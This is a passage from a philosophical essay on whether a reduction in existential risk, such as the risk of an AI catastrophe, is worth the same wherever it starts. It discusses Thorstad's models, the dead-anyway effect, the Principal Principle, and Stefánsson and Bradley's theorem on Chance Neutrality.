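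A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the poor allocations. One group of 797 people saw the same problems stated as probabilities of avoiding each disaster. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each probability, which spared them most of the arithmetic. Neither version improved the allocations. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59% of the group that saw them failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other groups.

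The 2,072 participants were members of the public making hypothetical choices, and Elga and colleagues would like to repeat the study with policymakers. They suggest that decision-makers compare complete spending plans, each labelled with its estimated reduction in overall risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time.

The participants misjudged how their spending would affect the overall risk. The results do not show that people value survival non-linearly, because the best allocation gives the highest overall chance of survival, and even a person who values prospects by the square of that chance should choose it.

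### The risks of later centuries

Surviving this century is worth less if something is likely to kill everyone in the next. Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, examines what this means for the value of reducing existential risk, starting from a simple model of Toby Ord's. Every century that humanity survives has the same value, v. Every century also carries the same risk of extinction, r, and extinction counts as zero. The probability of surviving this century is 1 − r, the probability of surviving this one and the next is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

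v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

The future is worth only four centuries like this one if the risk is 20% a century, but 999 if the risk is 0.1%.

Now suppose someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves all later risks as they were. If people survive this century, they get v from it and then face a future worth v(1 − r)/r. Together these come to v/r, which is the value of survival in the linear score. The reduction in percentage points is f · r, so the gain is

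f · r · v/r = f · v.

If every century carries the same risk of human extinction, and every century that humanity survives is equally valuable, halving this century's risk alone is worth half a century of human life, whether the risk falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. Eliminating this century's risk is worth only one century.

A cut of a fixed number of percentage points, d, is worth d · v/r, so it is worth less when the risk, r, is high. Cutting the risk from 50% to 40% is worth 0.1 × v/0.5 = 0.2v. Cutting it from 10% to zero is worth 0.1 × v/0.1 = v, five times as much. The difference comes entirely from what happens to the survivors, not from a bonus for removing the last of a risk. People who survive a century with a 50% risk face another 50% risk in the next, so survival is worth only 2v, compared with 10v when the risk is 10% a century.

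Many people who think existential risk is very high also think reducing it has astronomical value. Thorstad concludes that their pessimism weakens the case for reducing it. His argument doesn't require anyone to give up expected utility theory or to care less about future people. In one of his models, the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 50 times the value of the present century if the risk is 0.2%, but only half that value if the risk is 20%. If value doesn't grow, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century is worth five-ninths of the present century's value when the risk starts at 20%.

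Thorstad thinks the best reply is that the risk is high now but will soon fall. This is called the "time of perils" hypothesis, after a phrase used by the astronomer Carl Sagan. The table uses Thorstad's formula to show the value of cutting this century's risk by ten percentage points if the risk eventually fell to 0.1% a century. The values are in centuries like the present one, and the last row assumes that the risk never falls.

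| How long the high risk lasts | Cutting this century's risk from 50% to 40% | Cutting this century's risk from 10% to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One century | 100 | 100 |
| Two centuries | 50 | 90 |
| Five centuries | 6.4 | 66 |
| Forever | 0.2 | 1 |

If the danger ends after this century, the two cuts are worth the same, because the survivors have the same future either way. Both are also worth far more than they would be if the risk never fell. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with one who has the same daily chance for a year. The first has a 64% chance of surviving the weekend, so it makes sense for her to spend a lot to improve it. The second will almost certainly die within the year whatever she does on the first day, so she would do better to enjoy the time she has.

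Thorstad doubts that the dangerous period will be short enough, or the later risk low enough. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but Thorstad finds little detail about how this would happen or why it would reduce the risk so much. Settling other planets would protect people much better from asteroids than from a hostile AI. Thorstad takes an economic model by Leopold Aschenbrenner more seriously. In this model, as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and safety matters more, so they spend enough on safety to drive the risk towards zero. But in the model the risk comes from consumption, while pessimists worry mostly about new technology. The model also relies on societies spending the right amount on safety, which they have not done so far.

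He leaves out an important argument that AI itself might end the dangerous period. For example, a single entity with control of advanced AI could manage all the other risks. The top row of the table is the best guide if building such AI is a danger that humanity has to get through only once, but the lower rows are closer to the truth if every new generation of AI brings a comparable danger.

In *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Muñoz Morán extends the model to cover several dangerous periods and different rates of growth in value. He considers a measure that removes one ten-thousandth of the risk for five years. With constant risk and constant value, the measure is worth about four hours of the world as it is now. With one dangerous period followed by safety, it is worth about three days. If the value of the future also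 grows with the cube of time, it is worth roughly 55,000 years. Adding a second dangerous period later lowers these last two figures by only about a fifth. All these calculations are linear in probability, yet the value of the same measure varies by a factor of about 100 million.

### What people would pay

Economists often value a safety measure by what people would pay for it, but money is usually worth less to a person after her death. In The Big Questions' *Another Rationality Test* (2011), a blog post that draws on ideas from the economist Richard Zeckhauser and the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, someone forces you to play Russian roulette with a six-shooter. If the gun holds two bullets, how much would you pay to remove both? If it holds four, how much would you pay to remove one? According to the post, the two amounts should be the same, but almost everyone gets this wrong.

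Suppose we divide the six chambers of the gun with four bullets into two groups of three, one full and the other holding a single bullet. If the hammer falls on the full group, you die, and what you paid makes no difference to you. If it falls on the other group, your payment has removed a one-in-three risk of dying. Two bullets in six chambers also carry a one-in-three risk, which you eliminate by paying to remove both. So the two payments buy the same thing in the only case where you would miss the money. This assumes that you have no use for money after your death. *Zeckhauser’s roulette*, an online discussion of the puzzle, specifies that you have no heirs and that any money you have left disappears when you die.

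The same reasoning gives a general formula. Let the value of survival be 1 and the value of death 0, and let x be the fraction of the value of survival that a person gives up, if she lives, in return for a cut of d in her risk. Her prospect is worth 1 − p without the cut and (1 − p + d)(1 − x) with it. She is indifferent when

x = d / (1 − p + d).

To cut her risk of death from 10% to zero, a person who maximizes expected utility will pay up to 0.1/1 = 10% of the value of survival. To cut it from 50% to 40%, she will pay up to 0.1/0.6 = 16.7%. Both cuts add the same amount to her expected utility before she pays. She will pay more at the higher risk because giving up the money matters to her only if she survives, and she is less likely to survive.

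Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996), in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*, call this the "dead-anyway" effect. It requires only that money be worth less after death than in life, not that it be worthless. In their main numerical example, an extra dollar left behind is worth a fifth as much as an extra dollar in life. By their formula, a person would then give up about 40% of her wealth to go from a 10% risk to zero, and about 53% to go from 50% to 40%. If an extra dollar were worth as much to her after death as in life, she would pay the same for both reductions.

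Financial markets could also remove the effect. Breyer and Felder (2005), in *Mortality Risk and the Value of a Statistical Life*, point out that Pratt and Zeckhauser's explanation assumes that people cannot buy annuities or life insurance. An annuity lets someone exchange the money she would leave at death for more money while she lives, so the money she could spend on safety is no longer worth so little to her. But annuities work because some customers die early and their money goes to the others, so they could not work for a catastrophe that either kills everyone or spares everyone.

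A dying patient may be willing to spend everything she has on a small chance of a cure, but Pratt and Zeckhauser warn governments not to spend public money this way, because a dollar is still worth a dollar to the taxpayers who provide it. If everyone were equally wealthy, people who didn't yet know their own risks would want the government to buy the same reduction in risk with the last dollar it spends on each group. This saves as many lives as the budget allows, which is also the best result by the linear score. Estimates of the value of a statistical life need little correction, because they come from people whose risk of death is small.

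The correction does less for a risk of extinction, where the taxpayers are all in the same danger as the patient. It then matters whether only survivors bear the burden of reducing the risk. Money spent on safety this year reduces what people consume before any catastrophe, as in Jones's model, so they bear the cost whether or not humanity survives. But people may lose nothing from delaying a useful technology if they all die before it would have arrived. Suppose survival is worth 100, and such a delay reduces that value by 15% and cuts the risk by ten percentage points. A linear valuer accepts the delay when the risk is 50%, because 0.6 × 85 = 51 is more than 50. She rejects it when the risk is 10%, because 85 is less than 90. She values every percentage point of survival probability equally, though someone who saw only these two decisions might think she cared less about removing the last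 of a risk.

The amounts people say they would pay usually show the opposite pattern. Pratt and Zeckhauser report that people value a cut in the risk of death from 30% to 20% less than a cut from 10% to zero. They attribute this to the certainty effect, the tendency to give extra weight to a change that makes an outcome certain or impossible. They also cite a version of Russian roulette that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky discussed in 1979, in which people care more about removing the only bullet than about removing one of four. By the formula above, someone with no use for money after death should pay twice as much to remove one of four, because removing it is worth a third of the value of survival to her, while removing the only bullet is worth a sixth. The dead-anyway effect therefore cannot explain the common answer, and makes it harder to reconcile with expected utility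 theory.

An experiment with imaginary pills suggests that some people treat the step from no risk to a tiny risk as special. In 1998, Olivier Chanel asked people to imagine a billion identical pills, one of them deadly, and to say whether they would swallow one for $220,000. About half refused, Blasco and Chichilnisky (2018) report in *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks*. If these people valued money linearly, their refusal would mean that they valued their own lives at more than $220 trillion. Blasco and Chichilnisky show that strong risk aversion could explain a refusal at odds of one in a billion. But some people said they would refuse however many harmless pills there were. Expected utility theory cannot explain that, because as the risk of death shrinks towards zero, the value of the gamble approaches the value of being alive and $220,000 richer.

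Blasco and Chichilnisky conclude that the theory needs an extra term for catastrophes that does not shrink with their probability. Answers to a hypothetical offer are weak evidence for this. Many of those who refused probably take the risk of crossing busy roads for much less than $220,000, and some may not have believed that the odds were as good as promised. The question was also about accepting a new risk, not paying to remove an existing one. Even taken at face value, the answers suggest only that people put a special value on having no risk at all. They give no reason to think that a cut from 50% to 40% is worth more or less than a cut from 40% to 30%.

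The preference for removing the only bullet could still be a mistake. Elga and colleagues' participants also gave too little weight to large risks, which was clearly a mistake, because their task was to minimise the overall risk. *Zeckhauser's roulette* suggests that people imagine how foolish they would feel if they died because they had been too cheap to buy complete safety. But a person who understands the arithmetic and has no use for money after her death might still pay more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four. If so, she must care about something besides her chance of survival and the money she would have left, and freedom from the risk is an obvious candidate.

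## What follows if chances should guide belief?

Someone may put a special value on being free of a risk. To show that she is irrational, a defender of the linear score must derive it from something she already accepts. Stefánsson and Bradley gave such a derivation in 2015, using a standard theory of desire and two premises. The first premise, the Principal Principle, is that credence should match known chance. The second, Chance Neutrality, is that once we know whether something happened, it doesn't matter what its chance was. The theory and the two premises together entail Linearity, so anyone who rejects the linear score has to give up at least one of the three.

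### The Principal Principle

Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, introduces the principle with some questions about a coin that someone will toss at noon. You are sure that it has a 50% chance of landing heads, and you know nothing else of relevance. How strongly should you believe that it will land heads? The answer is 50%, of course. Now suppose you also learn that the coin's weight is off-centre and that it landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you somehow remain sure that its chance of heads at noon is 50%. The answer is still 50%. Past tosses are evidence about the next one only because they are evidence about the chance, and you have already made up your mind about that. (It may be unreasonable to stay so sure, but that is a separate fault.)

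If you are unsure of the chance of an event, your credence in it should be the average of the possible chances, weighted by your credence in each. In Lewis's example, you have a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. Your credence in heads should then be 0.27 × 0.5 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.8 = 0.62.

In symbols, the principle is

P(A | Ch(A) = x) = x.

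Here P is a person's credence, the vertical bar means "given that", and Ch(A) = x is the proposition that the chance of A is x. If someone knows that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%, her credence that it will happen should be 10%.

The Principal Principle applies only to people who have no inadmissible information, which is Lewis's term for information that bears on the outcome in some way other than through the chance. Suppose a perfectly reliable oracle tells you that the coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and also that it will land heads. You should then be certain of heads, even though the chance is 50%. The oracle's prediction is inadmissible, and so is a witness's report of how the noon toss landed, though a record of earlier tosses is admissible.

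Most philosophers accept some version of the principle, but it is hard to say why it is true. Barrett and Chen (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness, Exchangeability, and the Principal Principle*, point out that it does not follow from the axioms of probability. A person can be certain that a coin is fair and still be 90% confident that it will land heads without violating those axioms. Some philosophers argue that following the principle makes beliefs more accurate, but critics reply that these arguments may already assume that belief should follow chance.

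Barrett and Chen offer their own derivation of the principle for long series of coin tosses. They assume that a person ignores the order of the tosses, so she considers heads-heads-tails exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads. By a theorem of Bruno de Finetti, her credences then work as if the coin had a fixed bias and she were unsure what it was. The usual law for a fair coin allows an endless series of tosses that all land heads. Barrett and Chen replace it with a law that rules out any endless series in which the share of heads does not settle at one half. If she accepts this law, she must be certain that the bias is one half, so her credence in heads on each toss must be exactly 50%. The derivation works well for coins, but it gives the principle less support in the case of an AI catastrophe, which would not be one trial in a long series of similar ones.

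### Desirability as an average

The theory of desire behind the theorem comes from Richard Jeffrey. The desirability of a proposition, V(A), measures how good it would be to learn that A is true. Suppose a student hears that her exam results have arrived. Passing is worth 100 to her and failing 20, and her credence that she passed is 75%. The news that her results have arrived is then worth 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 20 = 80.

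In general, if A can be true in several mutually exclusive ways, A₁ to Aₙ, its desirability is

V(A) = V(A₁) · P(A₁ | A) + … + V(Aₙ) · P(Aₙ | A).

The weights in this average are credences, so the theory is linear in credence but leaves open how to value chances.

A claim about chances can be good or bad news too. Learning that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% would be better news than learning that it is 50%. To include such claims, Stefánsson and Bradley describe every possibility by both what happens and what the chances are. Surviving a 10% risk and surviving a 50% risk are then different possibilities, and a person may value them differently. The framework is compatible with different views of what chances are and of whether they depend on what actually happens.

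### The theorem

Let S be survival, C catastrophe, and R the proposition that the chance of catastrophe is p. Chance Neutrality says that learning R makes no difference to someone who already knows the outcome:

V(S and R) = V(S), and V(C and R) = V(C).

Linearity says that

V(R) = (1 − p) · V(S) + p · V(C).

The proof starts from Jeffrey's rule. If R is true, humanity either survives or does not, so the desirability of R is an average of the two cases:

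V(R) = V(S and R) · P(S | R) + V(C and R) · P(C | R).

Chance Neutrality lets us drop R from the values:

V(R) = V(S) · P(S | R) + V(C) · P(C | R).

By the Principal Principle, a person who learns R should have a credence of p in catastrophe and 1 − p in survival. Putting these in gives

V(R) = V(S) · (1 − p) + V(C) · p,

which is Linearity. A ten-point cut in risk is then worth the same wherever it starts.

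The same proof works for any number of outcomes. Let A₁ to Aₙ be mutually exclusive outcomes that cover every possibility, and let L be the proposition that their chances are α₁ to αₙ. Writing Σ for the sum over all the outcomes, we get

V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ and L) · P(Aᵢ | L), by Jeffrey's rule,

= Σ V(Aᵢ) · P(Aᵢ | L), by Chance Neutrality,

= Σ V(Aᵢ) · αᵢ, by the Principal Principle.

### What each premise does

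Under Chance Neutrality, past danger does not affect the value of an outcome, and under the Principal Principle, credences should match known chances. Stefánsson and Bradley state that these two premises and Linearity are independent, meaning that none implies another by itself. They give no examples, but examples are easy to find.

The person who values a prospect by the square of its chance of survival can follow the Principal Principle. Suppose she thinks survival is worth less if humanity was in danger beforehand. Survival is worth 100 to her if it was certain, 90 if it had a 90% chance and 50 if it had a 50% chance, while catastrophe is always worth 0. A 90% chance of survival is then worth 0.9 × 90 = 81 to her, and a 50% chance is worth 0.5 × 50 = 25. Her credences match the chances, but she violates both Chance Neutrality and Linearity.

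Someone else could reach the same figures by distrusting chances. He values survival at 100 whatever its chance was. But when he learns that survival has a 90% chance, his credence in it is only 81%, and when he learns that it has a 50% chance, his credence is only 25%. He satisfies Chance Neutrality but violates the Principal Principle. Since both people put the same value on every cut in risk, one could not tell from those values alone whether someone has her unusual desire or his strange beliefs.

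Linearity can also hold when Chance Neutrality fails. Suppose a woman thinks the chance of survival is either 40% or 60%, with a credence of one half in each. Surviving against the odds pleases her, so she values survival at 106 if its chance was 40% and at 96 if it was 60%. She also finds a catastrophe slightly less bad if humanity had a good chance of avoiding it, so she values it at −4 in the 40% case and 6 in the 60% case. By Jeffrey's rule, survival is worth 100 to her overall and catastrophe 0. A 40% chance of survival is worth 0.4 × 106 − 0.6 × 4 = 40, and a 60% chance is worth 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 6 = 60. These are the values Linearity requires, because her two feelings about chance cancel out.

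Linearity also doesn't imply the Principal Principle. Someone who doesn't care how a coin lands satisfies Linearity about the coin whatever they believe about how it will land, because the average of two equal values is the same however they are weighted.

By the theorem, anyone who accepts both the Principal Principle and Linearity has to accept the linear score. Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but argue that rationality does not require Linearity, and they conclude that it does not require Chance Neutrality either.

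### Complications about chances

Chances change over time. Lewis imagines someone who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every junction. Her chance of reaching the centre by noon is 42% when she enters. It falls to 26% by 11:30 after some bad turns, rises to 78% by 11:45, and is 100% from 11:49, when she arrives. A claim about a chance must therefore specify a time. This is especially important for Chance Neutrality, because on most theories survival has a chance of 100% once it has happened, and the question is whether its earlier chance matters. If every chance in the proof refers to the same time, the proof still works.

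Linearity also needs an exception for inadmissible information. Suppose a lottery has two equally likely prizes, and the oracle reveals that it will pay the smaller one. The lottery is then worth the smaller prize, not the average of the two. No defender of Linearity should want it to apply here, so the exception does not weaken the view.

A harder problem arises for theories on which the whole pattern of events in history determines the chances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a coin that has landed heads in about half of a fairly small number of tosses, which makes its chance of heads one half. The next million tosses then have a tiny but positive chance of all landing heads. But if they did, nearly all the tosses in history would be heads, and the chance of heads would be close to 1. So if you are certain that the chance is one half, you can rule out a million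 heads in a row, which contradicts the Principal Principle's requirement that you give that outcome some credence.

In 1994 Lewis and the philosopher Ned Hall independently proposed a correction, the New Principle:

P(A | Ch = ch) = ch(A | Ch = ch).

Here Ch = ch is the proposition that the function ch gives the true chances. Credence in A should match the chance of A on the assumption that these are the true chances. On the assumption that the chance of heads is one half, a million heads in a row has zero chance, so the contradiction disappears. Vranas argues in *Who's Afraid of Undermining?* that the original principle may be consistent with these theories, which would make the correction unnecessary.

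Stefánsson and Bradley say that much the same theorem follows from the New Principle. This is right for ordinary outcomes, but their proof requires the corrected chance of each outcome to equal its plain chance, and for a million heads the plain chance is positive while the corrected chance is zero. In such cases the proof gives an average that uses the corrected chances. The difference between the two chances is negligible for most particular events, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, because a single event hardly affects the overall pattern. There is no difference if chances are independent of how things turn out.

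### Chances as news about something else

A chance can matter to someone who places no value on chances themselves. Stefánsson and Bradley give the example of a patient who already knows that she has a disease. Learning that her chance of getting it was very low may be further bad news, because doctors are less likely to have a good treatment for a rare disease. Similarly, people who learn that they have survived a 50% risk of an AI catastrophe may fear that the next century will be just as dangerous. On Thorstad's model, their future would be worth less than if the risk had been 10%. They would violate Chance Neutrality as stated above, although they care only about what happens.

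Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this objection by restating Chance Neutrality for complete possible worlds. Such a world includes everything that ever happens, such as which treatments doctors have and how every later century turns out. Someone who knew all of that could learn nothing more about events from the chances, so the chances could matter to her only if she cared about them for their own sake. The proof then shows that a lottery over complete worlds is worth the chance-weighted average of the worlds' values.

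This restricted result is not quite enough to establish the linear score for AI risk. Survival could mean any of many complete worlds, which differ in value, so the formula d · [u(S) − u(C)] follows from the restricted theorem only if the average value of survival is the same at every level of risk.

### Is it irrational to act against the chances?

Philosophers usually treat the Principal Principle as a rule about belief. Stefánsson and Bradley argue that it is also a rule of practical rationality, at least for people choosing between lotteries with known chances. It is unclear why someone who bets once should be persuaded by an obvious argument for the principle, which is that anyone who bets against the known chances will lose money in the long run. Only an infinite number of bets would guarantee the loss. The argument is even less helpful for human extinction, which can happen only once.

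They find a better argument in stochastic dominance. Suppose Alice can enter one of two free lotteries, each of which pays either $100 or nothing, and she cares only about the money in this choice. She knows that the first has a 0.3 chance of paying and the second a 0.2 chance. Choosing the second would clearly be irrational. Now suppose she knows these chances but violates the Principal Principle, with a credence of 0.2 that the first lottery would pay and 0.3 that the second would. If she follows her credences, she will choose the second lottery.

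The same thing can happen to anyone whose credences do not match the known chances. All the main theories of rational choice, including some rivals of expected utility theory, imply that people should respect stochastic dominance with respect to their own credences. If a person's credences match the known chances, she will also respect stochastic dominance with respect to those chances. Otherwise, given enough lotteries to choose from, we can find a pair for which she prefers the one that is worse by the chances, as Alice does. So people who follow any of these theories obey the Principal Principle if and only if they respect stochastic dominance about known chances.

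A sceptic could reply that Alice chose sensibly given her beliefs, and that only her beliefs are at fault. Stefánsson and Bradley do not fully answer this, because they assume that the principle is a correct rule about belief. But their argument shows that breaking the principle can lead to a bad decision even when there is only one choice to make. If the prize were humanity's survival, Alice would be choosing a programme that gives humanity a 20% chance over one that gives it 30%, knowing both figures.

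### Choice from Chance

Lewis thought the Principal Principle captured everything we know about chance. In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley argues that Choice from Chance is more basic. Under this rule, an agent chooses the action that gives the good outcome the higher chance.

He argues that the rule about action implies the rule about belief, but not the other way round. The argument assumes that people choose the action with the highest expected utility by their own credences. A person might have to choose between two bets with the same prize, one on rain tomorrow and the other on snow. If rain has the higher chance, Choice from Chance requires her to bet on rain. She will do this only if she has a higher credence in rain than in snow. Her credences must therefore rank events in the same order as their chances.

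If there are enough events to compare, her credences must also equal the chances. When an event has a chance of one half, a bet on it and a bet against it are equally good, so her credence in it must be one half. We can split that event into two equally likely parts and show that her credence in each must be a quarter, then split those parts the same way. Eventually this fixes all her other credences.

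The opposite derivation fails because an action can be bad news without having bad effects. Bradley uses an example from Robert Nozick. Your father was either Professor S, in which case you have inherited a fatal disease and will die young, or Mr T, in which case you will live a long life. People with the disease tend to become academics, and you have to choose between an academic career and an athletic one. Becoming an academic would be a bad sign for your health, but it would not make you ill, so if you would enjoy academic life more, you should choose it. With a rule about belief, you can work out which choice would be better news. To work out what to do, you also need the claim, included in Choice from Chance, that an action is worth choosing to the extent that the chances it brings about are desirable.

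Arif Ahmed has suggested a counterexample to Choice from Chance. Wearing armour would raise your chance of surviving a battle, but an oracle who is never wrong tells you that you will either survive without armour or die wearing it. The principle seems to recommend the armour. Bradley replies that if you are certain you would die wearing it, you should also believe that your chance of surviving in it is zero. This is stricter than his view in an earlier paper with Stefánsson, where the coin keeps its 50% chance even though the oracle has told you how it will land. Anyone who prefers the earlier view can keep Choice from Chance by limiting it to people without inadmissible information.

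When there are more than two outcomes, Choice from Chance leads to stochastic dominance, again assuming that people maximise expected utility. Suppose an urn holds 1 red ball, 10 black balls and 89 white balls. One ticket pays $1,000 for red and $10 for black, and another pays $1,000 for red and $10 for white. Both give a 1% chance of $1,000, but the second gives a 90% chance of winning at least $10 and the first only 11%. The second is therefore better, however much or little an extra dollar is worth.

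Stochastic dominance often does not settle which option is better, as another of Bradley's examples shows. A disease will infect 80% of a population and kill 10% of those infected. A vaccine prevents infection but carries a 15% risk of side effects that are worse than having the disease and surviving. An unvaccinated person has a 92% chance of doing at least as well as catching the disease and surviving, while a vaccinated person has only an 85% chance. These figures do not support Bradley's claim that vaccination gives a higher chance of doing at least as well as any given outcome. Vaccination may still be right, since it removes an 8% risk of death, but to show this we have to say how much worse death is than the side effects.

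The earlier example of strict surveillance has the same structure. Surveillance made both catastrophe and a flourishing future less likely, so neither option stochastically dominates the other.

### Must a lower risk always be better?

Bradley bases Choice from Chance on Monotonicity, the claim that if one outcome is better than another, a higher chance of the better outcome is more desirable than a lower one. He adds that we should judge actions by the chances they bring about, and that the chance of an outcome given an action measures how effective the action is at producing it. With these additions, Monotonicity and Choice from Chance are equivalent.

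Some people seem to want a lower chance of something good. Stefánsson and Bradley describe Ann, a mountaineer who very much wants to survive but sees little value in a climb without danger. Suppose a perfectly safe climb is worth 10 to her, surviving a climb with a 1% risk of death is worth 60, and death is worth −1,000. The dangerous climb is then worth 0.99 × 60 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 49.4, so she prefers a 99% chance of survival to certain survival. She is not simply reckless, since she would prefer this climb to one with a 5% risk of death, which would be worth only 26 even if surviving it were worth 80.

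Bradley's informal version of Monotonicity applies only when other things are equal, and for Ann they are not. She sees surviving a dangerous climb and surviving a safe one as different outcomes, and Bradley allows the description of an outcome to include the riskiness of the action. Stefánsson and Bradley similarly argue that if the danger is part of the outcome, her choice does not violate stochastic dominance, because only the dangerous climb can give her the outcome she values most.

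The problem with this defence is that it makes Monotonicity hardly applicable to people like Ann. Monotonicity compares different chances of the same two outcomes. If the chance of death is itself part of each outcome, two climbs with different chances of death never have the same outcomes, so the principle does not apply. Whether Ann should prefer the safer climb then depends on how much she values the danger.

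If certain survival is worth 100 and an AI catastrophe is worth 0, someone would prefer a 10% risk of catastrophe to no risk only if surviving that risk were worth more than 111. Having been in such danger seems unlikely to make humanity's survival so much better. Almost everyone can therefore accept that a lower chance of catastrophe is better, provided that nothing else changes.

### How much better?

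Any valuation that rises with the chance of survival satisfies both Monotonicity and Choice from Chance, so they do not determine how much each reduction in risk is worth. The table adds a third valuation to the two compared earlier, on the same scale from 0 to 100.

| How a person values a chance of survival | Cutting the risk from 50% to 40% | Cutting the risk from 10% to zero |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the chance | 10 | 10 |
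| By the square of the chance | 11 | 19 |
| By the square root of the chance | 6.7 | 5.1 |

People with any of these valuations can have credences that match the chances, and they all prefer less risk to more. But the theorem implies that only the linear valuer can also satisfy Chance Neutrality. If catastrophe is worth 0 whatever its chance was, the person who squares the chance must value surviving a 50% risk at only 50, while the person who takes the square root must value it at about 141.

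Bradley's assumption about expected utility leads to the linear score only if we also assume Chance Neutrality, which says that survival is equally good whatever the danger beforehand, and catastrophe equally bad. *Chance as a Guide to Life* includes a proof that when the chances are known, we should rank actions by the chance-weighted average of their outcomes' values. But in that proof, two possibilities count as the same outcome only if they are equally good. If surviving a 50% risk is worse than surviving a 10% risk, they are different outcomes, and the linear score does not follow.

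## Can a chance matter once the outcome is known?

Anyone who accepts the Principal Principle and does not care about past chances has to value risk reductions linearly, so the case for the linear score depends on whether it can be rational to care about past chances. Caring about them often seems pointless. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine that you drive home from work and then notice that one of your wheels is so loose that only great luck kept it from coming off on the motorway. You may shudder, and you should get the wheel fixed, but on the standard view in economics and risk analysis the risk was not bad for you, because there was no accident.

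Stefánsson and Bradley call the view behind this answer Chance Instrumentalism. It holds that a chance is valuable only because it helps to bring about the thing it is a chance of, or is evidence that the thing will happen. This implies Chance Neutrality, because once you have won or lost a lottery, the chance you had of winning adds no value beyond that of the outcome itself. Stefánsson and Bradley reject the view. They claim that a rational person may care about chances for their own sake, not that everyone should.

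Many people feel that learning they have a lethal disease would be worse if they also learned that it strikes one person in a billion. According to Stefánsson and Bradley, this is a counterexample to Chance Neutrality only if the news about the odds is harder to accept because it is worse. If it is worse only because it is harder to accept, the patient cares about her distress, not the chance itself.

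### Ann's mountain and Bob's watch

One of Stefánsson and Bradley's main examples is Ann, a mountaineer who sees little value in a safe climb. She wants enough risk to demand courage, and she values reaching the top more when she might well have failed than when success was guaranteed. Stefánsson and Bradley think this attitude is common and can apply even to crochet.

Bob's father receives a watch as a present. He already has one, so he decides to give the new one to Bob's sibling. Bob does not particularly want a watch, but he is outraged. When his father offers to toss a coin for it, Bob is satisfied. If he loses, he has no watch, just as under the original plan, but he thinks it far better to lose a fair toss than never to have had a chance.

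Bob's complaint resembles a famous objection to applying expected utility theory to whole societies. The economist John Harsanyi argued that moral judgements should give equal weight to everyone's interests, so that a policy is as good as the sum of the expected utilities it gives to each person. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, objected that this leaves out the value of a fair chance. Suppose two patients have equal claims to one dose of medicine. Giving it to either patient yields a utility of 1 for that patient and 0 for the other, for a total of 1. Tossing a coin gives each an expected utility of a half, which also totals 1. On Harsanyi's view all three policies are equally good, but Diamond thought society should prefer the coin.

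Jeffrey's rule for desirability means that one cannot agree with him and still keep Chance Neutrality by holding that a fair chance is good before the toss but does not matter afterwards. The toss can end in only two ways, and its desirability is the average of theirs. If the toss makes neither ending better, it cannot make the average better. So anyone who prefers the toss must think that, for at least one of the patients, that patient's getting the dose is better if it came about by a fair toss, and this violates Chance Neutrality.

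### Do Ann and Bob want something else?

A defender of Chance Instrumentalism can reply that the chance is only a means to some other good. Ann wants excitement, pride and the respect of other climbers, and Bob wants his father to treat him as his sibling's equal.

Stefánsson and Bradley think this gets Ann's reasons backwards. The excitement is a by-product of climbing, and she would value a simulated climb much less than a real one even if it were just as thrilling. She is proud of controlling her fear because she thinks real danger is worth facing, and she values other people's respect only if she deserves it. Bob does want fair treatment, but having a chance of the watch is part of being treated fairly.

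The reply about Bob seems right as long as one of the children is going to get the watch, though their father could also treat them equally by keeping it. The reply about Ann is less secure, because courage requires only that she believe the climb is dangerous. Suppose she crosses a slope that she expects to avalanche, and later learns that it was stable. She was just as brave as she would have been on a dangerous slope. If she is still disappointed, she cares about the real chance of death, as Stefánsson and Bradley claim. If she isn't, she cared only about facing what she believed was a danger, and we learn little about chances from her case.

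Living under a threat of extinction from AI would frighten many people, and a society that survived it might be anxious for years. These are real losses, but they come from believing there is a risk, even an imaginary one, rather than from the chance itself. A population that never heard of a 50% risk would not suffer them. Because these losses are part of what happens in a possible world, someone who counts them can still accept the restricted form of Chance Neutrality, which applies to complete possible worlds. To reject that form, she has to think that survival can be worth less after a risk even if nobody ever knew about the risk.

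### Can we describe the outcome differently?

The philosopher John Broome has suggested a more general way to defend principles of rationality, which is to describe the outcomes in more detail. Many apparent counterexamples then disappear. "No watch and fair treatment" is a different outcome from "no watch and unfair treatment". Ann's outcomes also differ, because she conquers a worthwhile mountain on the dangerous climb and a worthless one on the safe climb. These descriptions already include everything Ann and Bob care about, so learning the chances adds nothing, and neither of them violates Chance Neutrality.

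Stefánsson and Bradley answer that this saves the principle only formally. One mountain is worthwhile to Ann because it is risky, and one way of not getting the watch is fair to Bob because he had a chance of getting it. The new descriptions build these chances into the outcomes, which goes against the idea that chances do not matter in themselves. As Broome himself has pointed out, unrestricted use of the method would also make every principle of rationality trivial, since one can always find a description under which the offending preference satisfies the principle. Stefánsson and Bradley prefer to give up Chance Neutrality and explicitly include the chances in every outcome.

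A defender could allow a finer description of outcomes only where it is rational to care about the difference, but whether it is rational to care about past chances is what is in dispute. Redescribing outcomes also keeps Chance Neutrality but loses the linear score it was meant to support, because the score no longer follows once surviving a 50% risk and surviving a 10% risk count as different outcomes.

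### Lucky guesses

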